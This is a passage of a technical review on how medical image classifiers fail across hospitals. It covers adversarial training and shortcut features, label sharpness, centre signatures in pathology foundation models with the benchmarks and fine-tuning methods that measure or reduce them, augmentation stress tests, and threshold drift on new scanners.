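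Another test used pictures of land birds and water birds, with the bird on its usual background in 95% of the training images. All ten networks with a total limit, and six of the ten with a per-pixel limit, lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks on test images with the backgrounds reversed. These results match the linear theory, although both tests used artificially combined pictures.

Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller proportion of their ordinary accuracy than other networks did on photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and angles. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, they kept roughly the same proportion as other networks. Corruptions such as noise and blur damage the object and its background alike, so they leave the association between the two intact.

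Adversarial training therefore gave these networks no special protection against corruption, but on PathMNIST it raised the retained proportion from 28% to 60%. The two studies differ in image size, subject and attack limits. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

### Which changes adversarial training should help with

Wang and colleagues found in a linear analysis that perturbed training data can either increase or reduce reliance on a shortcut, which helps reconcile these results. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. Standard adversarial training, which recalculates the perturbations at every step, gave similar results in their simulations. They found improvements when they limited the perturbation of each feature, but no consistent improvement when they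 limited the total perturbation.

They attribute the direction of the effect to how easily each feature separates the classes, whereas Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the feature's range. Wang and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with their calculations, because they gave every feature the same amount of random variation. Any feature that differed more between the classes therefore also separated them more easily.

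In both analyses, adversarial training favours features that are hard for the attacker to reverse, whether or not they are related to the disease. The following illustrative examples show roughly what one would expect for medical images when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly.

| Feature | Example | Likely effect on the network's reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, hard to reverse | Outline of an enlarged heart | Stays or rises |
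| Medical, easy to reverse | Faint texture of early disease | Falls |
| Shortcut, hard to reverse | White letter in a dark corner | Stays or rises |
| Shortcut, easy to reverse | Faint traces of file compression | Falls |

An attacker limited to changes of 4/255 per pixel cannot erase a white letter. Adversarial training should therefore help if a new hospital's images differ mainly in faint patterns, which noise and compression disturb. It may do harm if the new hospital reverses the association between the disease and a conspicuous feature, such as a marker, a chest drain or the patient's posture. It has no obvious way to correct for a new hospital that labels images by a different rule. It is also expected to reduce accuracy at the training hospitals, because some faint patterns are real signs of disease.

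Before installing the classifier, a developer with pooled data can check whether adversarial training has harmed it by making it rely more on image features that identify the hospital. This has probably happened if adversarial training lowers accuracy mainly among patients who don't fit the association between hospital and disease.

The same mechanism can make a pooled classifier look safer than it is. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 photographs a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. When the test images had the same correlation, strengthening it raised accuracy by up to four times as much under attack as without an attack. A conspicuous hospital signature could likewise improve accuracy under attack for patients from the pooled hospitals while making the classifier less accurate at other hospitals.

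### Label sharpness in medical and ordinary images

Medical classifiers seem to be especially vulnerable to small perturbations. A study cited by *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* found that after perturbations of about 1/255 of the brightness range, classifiers correctly labelled only 6.4% of MRI images, 23.9% of mammograms and 25.6% of CT images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, suggest that the datasets are part of the reason. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas photographs of different objects usually differ throughout.

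They measure this with label sharpness. With labels of 0 and 1, it is

$$\hat K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\|x_j-x_k\|},$$

calculated over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images, half from each class. The numerator is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels. Label sharpness is therefore 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images that have different labels. It was typically about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for seven medical collections and $1\times10^{-4}$ for four ordinary ones, so the closest such pair was about two and a half times closer in the medical data.

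The researchers trained six network designs on each collection, using 500 to 1,750 images at a time, and measured how much an attack raised the loss. Depending on the design, the correlation between label sharpness and this increase was between 0.47 and 0.77 for perturbations of 1/255, and between 0.18 and 0.58 for perturbations of 8/255.

Konz and Mazurowski's theorem gives a lower bound on the average distance to a misclassified point, and this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the true label sharpness. A network with a smaller bound can be more vulnerable but need not be. The correlations rest on 11 collections, and medical and ordinary images differ in many ways besides label sharpness. Konz and Mazurowski caution that they cannot establish label sharpness as the cause of the other main difference they found, that networks generalise less well from medical images.

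They did not study pooling, but the formula implies that the label sharpness of a full pool is never lower than that of any hospital in it, because the pool contains every pair of images found within each hospital, plus pairs from different hospitals. Suppose each patient has a single measurement. At hospital A, healthy patients measure up to 0.40 and diseased ones start at 0.60. Hospital B uses a higher threshold, so its healthy patients measure up to 0.59 and its diseased ones start at 0.79. Label sharpness is 5 at each hospital, because the closest pair with different labels is 0.20 apart. In the pool, a healthy patient from B at 0.59 is only 0.01 from a diseased patient from A at 0.60, so label sharpness rises to 100.

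Pooling data from hospitals that disagree about labels could therefore plausibly make a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. But the measure depends only on the single closest pair. One X-ray that appears twice with opposite labels would make it infinite, even if every other label were consistent, so it is a poor guide to how many patients are at risk. Differences in brightness between hospitals can also keep their images far apart, so the measure can stay low even when their labelling rules conflict.

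### The amount of training data and the attacker's knowledge of it

Pooling also increases the amount of data, which might make a network more robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion ordinary images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after an alteration. It followed

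$$\text{success rate in \%}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}),$$

so ten times as much data went with a fall of about 3 percentage points. Ten times as many weights went with a fall of about 13 points. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59, so part of the apparent benefit of data in this formula may belong to network size.

Careful selection of the data also seemed to matter. The best network was trained on a curated collection, and networks trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did not quite match it. This suggests that adding hospitals without checking their images and labels may bring little benefit, although the networks also differed in how they were trained.

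Most of the alterations in this study were visible, such as overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. None was a tiny perturbation calculated from the network's weights. The results are therefore better evidence about altered images in general than about adversarial risk, and they do not contradict Peng and Yang's proof that more data can worsen the damage from memorised errors.

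An attacker without access to the weights has to calculate the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how much this depends on the training data. They split the development data of each of three medical collections into two random halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on one half, and the substitute on the same half or the other. With the same network design for both, the target's AUC was:

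| Attack on the target | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Substitute trained on the same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Substitute trained on the other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The attack was weaker when it came from different data, but it still worked. On X-rays, the attack from the other half of the data reduced the AUC by about 70% as much as the attack from the same half. When the researchers randomly shuffled the perturbation's pixel values, the AUC stayed near 0.75, so the added noise alone did not cause the loss.

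The experiment also gives evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. A substitute trained on other patients has no information about the individual label errors that the target memorised, so an attack that still works must exploit something the two networks share. Nonrobust features are a plausible candidate. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that, on photographs, network designs that learned more from relabelled images were also more vulnerable to perturbations calculated on another network.

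Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems built on private data are harder to attack than those built on public data. A pool of private hospital records might share that advantage, but a pool of well-known public collections would not. Keeping the training data secret makes a harmful perturbation harder to find, but adversarial risk depends on whether one exists, which secrecy does not change. The two halves of the data also came from the same collection, so the experiment does not compare hospitals.

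### The missing comparison between one hospital and several

None of the studies covered here compares the adversarial risk of a classifier trained on data from one hospital with that of a classifier trained on data from several. The evidence on whether pooling raises or lowers adversarial vulnerability is indirect and conflicting.

Conflicting labels could increase the risk, because a network memorises them or because they put similar images on opposite sides of its decision boundary. A faint hospital signature could also increase it if an attacker can imitate the signature. But a larger pool may reduce the risk slightly. Mixing scanners may also help if a nonrobust feature predicts the disease on one machine but not another, because the feature is then less useful across the pool, unless the network can tell the machines apart.

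A direct test would compare a network trained on images from hospital A alone with one trained on images from A and B together, using training sets of equal size and equal disease frequency. Researchers would test both networks on the same patients from A and calculate each attack from the weights of the network under test. Repeating the experiment after one group of radiologists had relabelled all the images by a single rule would show how much of any difference came from conflicting labels. Compton and colleagues have already trained networks on four X-ray collections, separately and in pairs, which covers much of this design. Attacking those networks would be an easy first step, although the labels in those collections would still follow different rules.

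## Tissue slides: measuring how strongly a model encodes the medical centre

Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital from networks that had no reason to use it, so being able to identify it does not show that a network uses it as a shortcut. Researchers who study tissue slides have tried to measure how strongly a network's features reflect the hospital compared with the disease, which is more informative.

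To make a digital slide, a laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it into thin sections, stains them and scans them. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei bluish purple and most other tissue pink. The shades depend on the staining protocol and the concentration of the reagents, and *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* notes that they vary within laboratories as well as between them. Scanners add differences in optics, resolution, compression and image processing. Together, these differences give slides a hospital signature like the one in X-rays, though pathology papers usually refer to medical centres instead of hospitals.

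A pathology foundation model is a large network pretrained on many slides, usually without any diagnoses. It converts each small square of a slide, called a patch, into a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called features. Developers then keep these features fixed and train a much smaller classifier on them for each task, which they can do with few labelled patients. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that pretraining rewards a network for capturing patterns that recur in the data. A laboratory's staining recurs on every slide it produces, so the features carry the hospital signature along with the biology, and the smaller classifier can use that signature as a shortcut.

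### Ten models and the errors of their neighbours

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) measured the signature in 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five centres. A logistic regression on the features of ten public foundation models identified the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches, depending on the model, and the cancer type for 69% to 83%. Naming the most frequent centre every time would be right for only 25% of patches.

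The medical-centre figures may be somewhat too high. Each slide supplied ten patches, and the description of the experiment does not mention keeping them together when splitting the data. A classifier trained on nine patches from a slide could assign the tenth to the right centre by recognising the patient's tissue.

De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the training patches with the most similar features. For each error, they looked at the neighbours whose label matched the wrong answer. They used only breast and colon cancer, which both had patches from all five centres, so about a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the patch's own centre. They call such neighbours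 same-centre confounders and found more of them than expected in every model.

This shows that the centre influences which patches a model treats as similar, but not how many errors the centre causes. Some patches contain little that identifies the organ, so their nearest neighbours will resemble them in other ways, such as colour. The centre may then determine which wrong answer the classifier gives without having caused the error.

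### The Robustness Index for a single patch

De Jong and colleagues summarise the competition between disease and centre in a Robustness Index. For each of $n$ patches, take the 50 nearest neighbours. If $s_i$ of the neighbours of patch $i$ have its class and $m_i$ come from its centre, the index is

$$R=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}.$$

Above 1, the class has more influence on similarity than the centre does.

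Suppose 18 of a patch's 50 neighbours share only its class, 24 share only its centre, 6 share both and 2 share neither. The 6 count in both the numerator and the denominator, so the index for this patch is (18 + 6)/(24 + 6) = 0.80. Over all patches, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2, with 1.2, exceeded 1.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses the same name for a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both the patch's class and its medical centre, because either could explain the similarity. It then divides the number of neighbours that share only the class by the number that share exactly one of the two. For the same patch, this gives 18/(18 + 24) = 0.43. The next table adds two more invented patches.

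| Share only the class | Share only the centre | Share both | Share neither | Original index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 42 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.67 |

The original index has no upper limit, whereas PathoROB's runs from 0 to 1. Class and centre balance at 1 on the original scale and at 0.5 on PathoROB's. No formula converts other scores between the two scales, because the original index also depends on how many neighbours share both properties. A score of 0.8 is therefore well above the balance point on PathoROB's scale but below it on the original.

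Even PathoROB scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable. Its oesophagus dataset, in the version that Grisi and colleagues describe, has 500 patches for each combination of six tissue classes and three centres. Each patch has 1,000 possible neighbours that share only its class and 2,500 that share only its centre, so features with no information would score about 0.29. In a dataset with two classes and two centres in equal numbers, such features would score 0.5.

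### PathoROB's twenty models

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB and used it to test 20 foundation models on four datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the PathoROB researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

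A model's score can differ greatly between datasets. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 0.469 for Phikon-v2. It scored 0.768 on oesophageal tissue but 0.019 on lymph nodes from Camelyon, where almost all the informative neighbours came from the same centre as the patch and had the wrong class.

### Changing the colours or the features

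Kömen and colleagues tried two fixes that leave the foundation model unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours each image to match a reference before it enters the network. It cannot restore detail that a scanner has blurred, and it may remove colour differences that matter for diagnosis. Batch correction adjusts the features instead, for instance by giving them the same average at every centre. Together, the two methods considerably reduced the drop in accuracy across centres but did not eliminate it.

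Batch correction is also risky when disease frequencies differ. Take the earlier hospitals A and B, where 80% and 5% of patients are diseased, and suppose that disease raises a feature by 1 and hospital B's scanner raises it by 3. The average is 0.8 at A and 3.05 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves these values:

| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Hospital B | −0.05 | 0.95 |

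One threshold now works at both hospitals, but the gap between healthy patients at B and diseased patients at A is only 0.25, compared with the 1 that disease added to the feature before the correction. The gap equals 1 minus the difference in disease frequency between the hospitals. If every diseased case comes from one hospital and every healthy case from the other, the gap is zero because the correction has removed the effect of disease along with that of the scanner.

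*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* is more favourable, describing one such method as promising for combining slide collections but recommending external validation. The example suggests one reason for that caution, which is that a developer needs to know how the hospitals' patients differ before deciding what to subtract.

### A margin for each patch

In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues showed that PathoROB's index leaves out much of the data, because a patch contributes nothing if all its nearest neighbours share both its class and its centre. With the 11 neighbours used for Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model, so different models were in effect tested on different patches. The first informative neighbour typically ranked about 149th out of 20,400.

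Their alternative, the distributional robustness margin, searches outwards until it finds five patches that share only the class and five that share only the centre. It excludes patches from the same slide. If $d_{\text{class}}$ and $d_{\text{centre}}$ are the average distances to the two groups, the margin is

$$\frac{d_{\text{centre}}-d_{\text{class}}}{d_{\text{centre}}+d_{\text{class}}}.$$

For example, if a patch's average distance is 0.30 to patches that share its class and 0.20 to patches that share its centre, the margin is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means that the patch lies closer to different tissue from its own centre than to the same tissue from other centres.

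Across 20 models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 models had a positive median. Virchow2 and CONCH tied for the highest median, but 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2, compared with 22.5% with CONCH. In every model, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin.

The margin lets a developer find the vulnerable patches and check whether they belong to a particular centre or tumour type, although Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this use. It adds little for ranking models. Its ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of PathoROB's index, and simply measuring how well nearest neighbours identify the centre gave almost the same order in reverse (−0.94). The margin also requires centre labels and a dataset in which each class comes from several centres, and it cannot detect a confounder that nobody has recorded.

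### When the signature leads to errors

Grisi and colleagues tested whether a strong centre signature in a model's features predicts errors in a finished classifier. They used a procedure from PathoROB that resembles Zech and colleagues' artificial X-ray pools. They trained linear classifiers on each model's features while gradually strengthening the association between centre and diagnosis, from none to complete. They kept the number of training cases and the overall frequencies of classes and centres constant, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each classifier lost on balanced test data.

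Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. On new images from the training centres, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets. It was lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, for centres outside the training data, probably because other differences between centres also affected accuracy there. PathoROB's index predicted the losses at the training centres about as well as the margin did.

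This is good evidence that the signature makes a classifier more susceptible to a shortcut in the training pool. It doesn't show that the signature causes errors when the pool contains no shortcut, because the experiment measured each loss relative to the accuracy with no association between centre and label.

Ebbert and Della Corte's results show that the strength of a signature alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs on new slides. They used features from seven models to grade prostate cancer in patches from nine slides and to identify which slide each patch came from. HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature, with 90.3% accuracy, but also the best grading accuracy on slides left out of training, 59.7%. Virchow2 scored 81.0% and 47.2%. A model that captures prostate tissue in more detail may be better at both tasks.

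However, this comparison used only nine slides, all from one institution, so it measures differences between patients' slides, not between centres. The grading was also poor in general. Based on the published patch counts, always answering "Gleason pattern 4", the most common grade, would be right for an average of about 46% of the patches on a slide, almost as often as Virchow2 was.

### Fine-tuning with the same tissue under different scanners

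Filiot and colleagues further trained ten foundation models to make their features less sensitive to staining and scanners. The PathoROB index rose for every model, with the average going from 0.72 to 0.87 and Phikon-v2 going from 0.47 to 0.81.

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node patches from five Dutch centres grouped by scanner. The three centres with the same type of scanner formed one group and the other two each formed their own, so much of the "centre" signature came from the scanner. After fine-tuning, the features grouped by whether the patch contained a metastasis. None of the five centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

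Performance on other tasks improved slightly, with the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rising from 54.9 to 56.6. (The 43% gain in the paper's abstract is the average reduction in a model's summed rank on three benchmarks.) Some models got worse at some tasks. For example, a small model called H0-mini declined on five of the six tasks in a benchmark of patches and improved only under adversarial attack.

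All ten models lost less performance under adversarial attack after fine-tuning, so both weaknesses diminished here, but the sizes of the two improvements did not correspond. Virchow2's PathoROB index rose by only 0.06, while its loss under attack fell from 31.1 to 7.7. Phikon-v2's index rose by 0.34, but its loss fell only from 41.9 to 38.8.

Filiot and colleagues did not publish their training recipe, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), released in November, describes a complete one. The recipe uses a public dataset of neighbouring sections from one block containing 46 human tissues. Laboratory staff stained the sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of nearly the same tissue, aligned at 16,278 locations.

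1. Pick two versions and 900 locations.
2. Take a patch from one version and compare its features with those of all 900 patches in the other.
3. Adjust the network so that the patch from the same location becomes the most similar.

If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between location $i$ in one version and location $j$ in the other, the loss for each patch is, apart from some additional weights,

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/0.07}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/0.07}}.$$

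All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network cannot find the match by recognising either. Training adjusts only added weights, which number less than 5% of the original weights.

The method raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the developers used the same benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. But average performance at predicting gene activity and classifying slides, which they did not use to choose versions, also improved for every model. However, the method made several models' probabilities less reliable and, on TCGA, lowered the share of nearest neighbours with the right class by 0.010 to 0.030.

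In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also trained a small set of added weights, but on strongly altered images. They report fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

### What a smaller copy loses

A robust foundation model may be too slow for routine use. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, November 2026) tested four that classify 80 to 342 cells per second, and a slide can contain thousands of candidate cells. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Gao and colleagues asked whether the student also inherits the teacher's robustness to new scanners.

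The task was to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in breast cancer, using 50 cases from each of three scanners. The researchers trained on two scanners and tested on the third, repeating this so that each scanner was the test scanner once. The table gives the F1 score on the held-out scanner for two student models with the same teacher model, H-optimus-0.

| Network | ResNet-18 student | ConvNeXt-T student |
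|---|---|---|
| Trained without a teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distilled | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distilled, threshold corrected | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Distilled, threshold and batch statistics corrected | 0.777 | Not applicable |
| Distilled and retrained with images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Distillation alone raised the ResNet-18 student's F1 only slightly, and that gain may have been due to chance, but its AUC improved. The student ranked cells better, but its threshold for labelling a cell as dividing was wrong. On images from one new scanner, it labelled 21% of cells as dividing when 35% were.

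The threshold correction adds a constant $b$ to every student score $z$ before converting the score to a probability $\sigma(z+b)$. The computer chooses $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities $q$ on unlabelled cells from the new scanner. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_x \sigma\big(z(x)+b\big)=\sum_x q(x),$$

so the student's average probability becomes equal to the teacher's. The student thereby adopts the teacher's estimate of how common dividing cells are. Five unlabelled images were enough to come within 0.005 of the F1 from a threshold chosen with the correct labels.

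For ResNet-18, keeping the same proportion of positive answers as on the old scanners worked almost as well as the teacher-based correction when dividing cells were about equally common on all scanners. When the researchers changed the proportion of dividing cells to 20% or 60%, the teacher-based correction was better by 0.061 to 0.083.

For ResNet-18, the gain from retraining came mostly from seeing the new scanner's images, and the teacher added little. The repaired ConvNeXt-T came close to its teacher while classifying cells 62 to 98 times as fast as the large models. This approach requires the hospital to collect images from every new scanner, run the teacher on some of them and perhaps retrain. The experiment started from cells that experts had already marked, so it did not measure errors in finding them.

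### Pretraining on slides from more centres

Unlike a network trained on pooled labelled cases, one pretrained on pooled slides without diagnoses cannot learn that a centre predicts a disease. But the features it learns can make it easier or harder for a later classifier to use the centre as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

Some evidence favours broad pretraining. Robustness on PathoROB correlated with the amount of training data, and BIFOLD reports that large models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that diversity matters more than volume. However, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

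Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon make it hard to credit the number of slides or centres alone:

| Model | Slides used in pretraining | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million from one New York cancer centre | 0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 from TCGA | 0.11 |
| DINOv2-B | None (ordinary photographs) | 0.05 |
| Phikon | 6,000 from TCGA | −0.20 |
| Hibou-L | More than 1 million from a private collection | −0.44 |

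TCGA contains tissue from more than 140 institutions, but of the two models pretrained on it, one has a clearly positive margin and the other a clearly negative one. The network never trained on tissue slides has a higher margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it is slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Pretraining on slides can evidently make a network encode both the disease and the centre more strongly. However, these models also differ in size and training method, so a fair test would pretrain the same network once on slides from few centres and once on the same number from many.

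The fine-tuning results suggest why adding centres may not be enough. In an ordinary pool, each patient's tissue appears with only one stain and one scanner, so the laboratory's effect on the image is mixed with the patient's. The 91 versions of the same tissue block make it possible to tell them apart. Hospitals that plan to pool slides could create similar data by scanning a small shared set on each other's machines and staining neighbouring sections in each laboratory.

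## Testing a trained classifier with deliberately altered images

Altering existing test images by computer shows which changes make a trained classifier fail. This needs no images from a second hospital and is much cheaper than staining and scanning one block of tissue in 91 ways. That method shows how laboratories change an image, but few hospitals could afford it.

### Building a distribution-shifted dataset

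Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, tested networks trained to detect cancer in small tiles cut from tissue slides. They applied the same alteration $t$, at strength $m$, to every image in a labelled test set $X$ to produce a distribution-shifted dataset, $t(X,m)$. The patients and labels stay the same, so only the alteration can explain a difference in performance between $X$ and $t(X,m)$. For example, if accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when every pixel value $v$ becomes $255-v$, the network is sensitive to inverted colours. Repeating the test at several strengths shows how much change the network tolerates.

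The team used 15 alterations, including changes in brightness, added noise and JPEG compression. They also imitated differences in staining with a program that estimates how much of each H&E dye is present, multiplies the haematoxylin by one number and the eosin by another, and reassembles the image.

A failure on altered images identifies a weakness, but the weakness may not matter at a given hospital. If a network fails when brightness doubles, the developer still has to check whether the hospital's images are that much brighter. The alteration must also leave the disease visible. Heavy blur may remove the detail a pathologist would need from a tile, and an error on that tile then isn't evidence of a weakness in the network.

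### Training on heavily altered copies

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Pohjonen and colleagues designed StrongAugment, which applies two to five random alterations, each with a very wide range, to every training image. Brightness, for instance, can fall to a tenth of its original value or nearly double. They compared StrongAugment with two standard methods, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, and with RandAugment-HE, which other researchers had adapted to stained tissue.

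The researchers trained five networks per method on slides from 30 prostate cancer patients in Helsinki and tested them on PESO, a Dutch collection. On the unaltered Dutch images, all four methods gave similar AUCs. After small changes in stain intensity, networks trained with the two standard methods did no better than chance, while those trained with StrongAugment stayed accurate. When the researchers doubled the brightness, StrongAugment's AUC was 0.461 higher than TrivialAugment's, although TrivialAugment also varies brightness during training, over a slightly wider range. Networks trained on kidney tissue gave similar results when the researchers altered the stains.

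This comparison favours StrongAugment, because its training includes many of the alterations used in the test. However, its networks were also robust to noise, embossing and JPEG compression, which its training doesn't include.

Tests on real images from elsewhere are better evidence. On four other collections, from Helsinki, Stockholm and Nijmegen, networks trained with RandAugment or RandAugment-HE did about as well as StrongAugment's. On a fifth collection, from Vancouver, their AUCs were only 0.6 to 0.7. A developer who had only the first four would probably have approved these networks, though the altered images had already exposed their fragility. (The altered images do not show which property of the Vancouver slides caused the failure.)

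The team also took tissue from three new patients, prepared it in four laboratories on three brands of glass slide, and scanned every slide on two scanners, producing 72 images. StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 of them and TrivialAugment's on 28, but it beat RandAugment-HE by that much on only 10. It was at least 0.03 worse on one. A method designed for stains may therefore provide much of the benefit. All four laboratories belong to one hospital group, so this test provides little evidence about other patients or labelling rules.

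Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that developers using strong augmentation can concentrate on collecting biologically varied samples instead of samples from many scanners. If so, one reason for pooling data from different hospitals becomes weaker. Random changes in colour and sharpness should also make those parts of a hospital's signature less useful as a shortcut, but would leave other parts, such as printed text, intact. The team did not test this on a pool in which hospital and disease were linked.

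### A rough estimate of label noise

A classifier may score badly on a new collection because the collection's labels are wrong. To allow for this, Pohjonen and colleagues estimated the label noise in six collections. They trained a network on each, using StrongAugment and other measures to limit memorising, and treated the network's remaining failure to match the training labels as noise.

| Collection | Cancerous tiles in the training data | Estimated label noise |
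|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 30 prostate patients | 50% | 0.03% |
| Helsinki, 60 prostate patients | 50% | 17.0% |
| Stockholm, prostate | 23% | 9.6% |
| Nijmegen, prostate | 48% | 3.9% |
| Vancouver, prostate | 88.5% | 14.7% |
| Helsinki, kidney | 21% | 8.1% |

Two observers agreed on every annotation in the first collection, whereas in the second, one of six pathologists annotated each case during routine work. This difference in annotation may explain why two collections from the same hospital differ so much.

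To check the method, the team randomly flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in the cleanest collection, and the method estimated the noise at 5.5%, 10.21% and 20.16%. These estimates are close, but random errors are the easiest kind to estimate. Like the automated searches for suspect labels, the method can miss errors that follow a pattern, such as a pathologist's habit of drawing tumour edges too wide, and can count correct labels on difficult tiles as noise.

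The estimate may also depend on how common cancer is. The paper reports "discrimination performance", a term it uses elsewhere for AUC. If half the tiles are cancerous, randomly flipping 5% of the labels lowers a perfect classifier's AUC by 0.05, so the method works as intended. If 90% are cancerous, the same flips lower it by 0.16, because about a third of the tiles now labelled healthy are wrong. The Vancouver figure of 14.7% could therefore greatly overstate the share of wrong labels.

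Networks trained on the noisier collections did worse on other collections with every method, though those trained with StrongAugment lost the least performance. The collections also differ in sample type and scanner, so label noise may not be the only cause.

### Error rates that shift under a stable AUC

Pohjonen and colleagues judged their networks by AUC, which cannot show whether a hospital's threshold for flagging patients still works.

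In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) trained networks on CheXpert X-rays and tested them on altered images from CheXpert and MIMIC. They varied brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (a setting that changes mid-tones most), and measured the results separately by race and sex. In most cases the AUC stayed similar. But at a fixed threshold, the true positive rate (the share of diseased patients flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) rose or fell together, so the networks flagged more or fewer patients overall.

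These shifts were smaller in transformers than in the older network designs. But a transformer that had not first been trained on ordinary photographs was much less stable, so the advantage may come largely from that earlier training.

In an invented example, a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased patients, and the classifier flags scores above 1. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease.

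| Effect of the new images on every score | AUC | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84 of 100 | 1,571 of 9,900 |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.92 | 50 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 |
| Raised by 1 | 0.92 | 98 of 100 | 4,950 of 9,900 |

Similar shifts occur in real use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Google's mammography system using older images, then ran it at two London screening services without using its results in patient care. The AUC was 0.98, as before. But the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, so the team had to change the threshold after about two weeks. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, thresholds chosen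 to detect 90% of cases in one dataset detected between 74% and 97% in others.

A new threshold does not always solve the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one threshold for all machines, it detected 90.5% of cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. A separate threshold raised the Philips figure only to 77.1%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 35 cancers, of which the system detected 27 instead of 23. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same women they tested.

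Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that needs no labels. Let $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the share of patients on the new scanner who score at or below $s$, and $F_{\text{old}}$ the same for the old scanner. The method replaces each score $s$ with

$$F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big),$$

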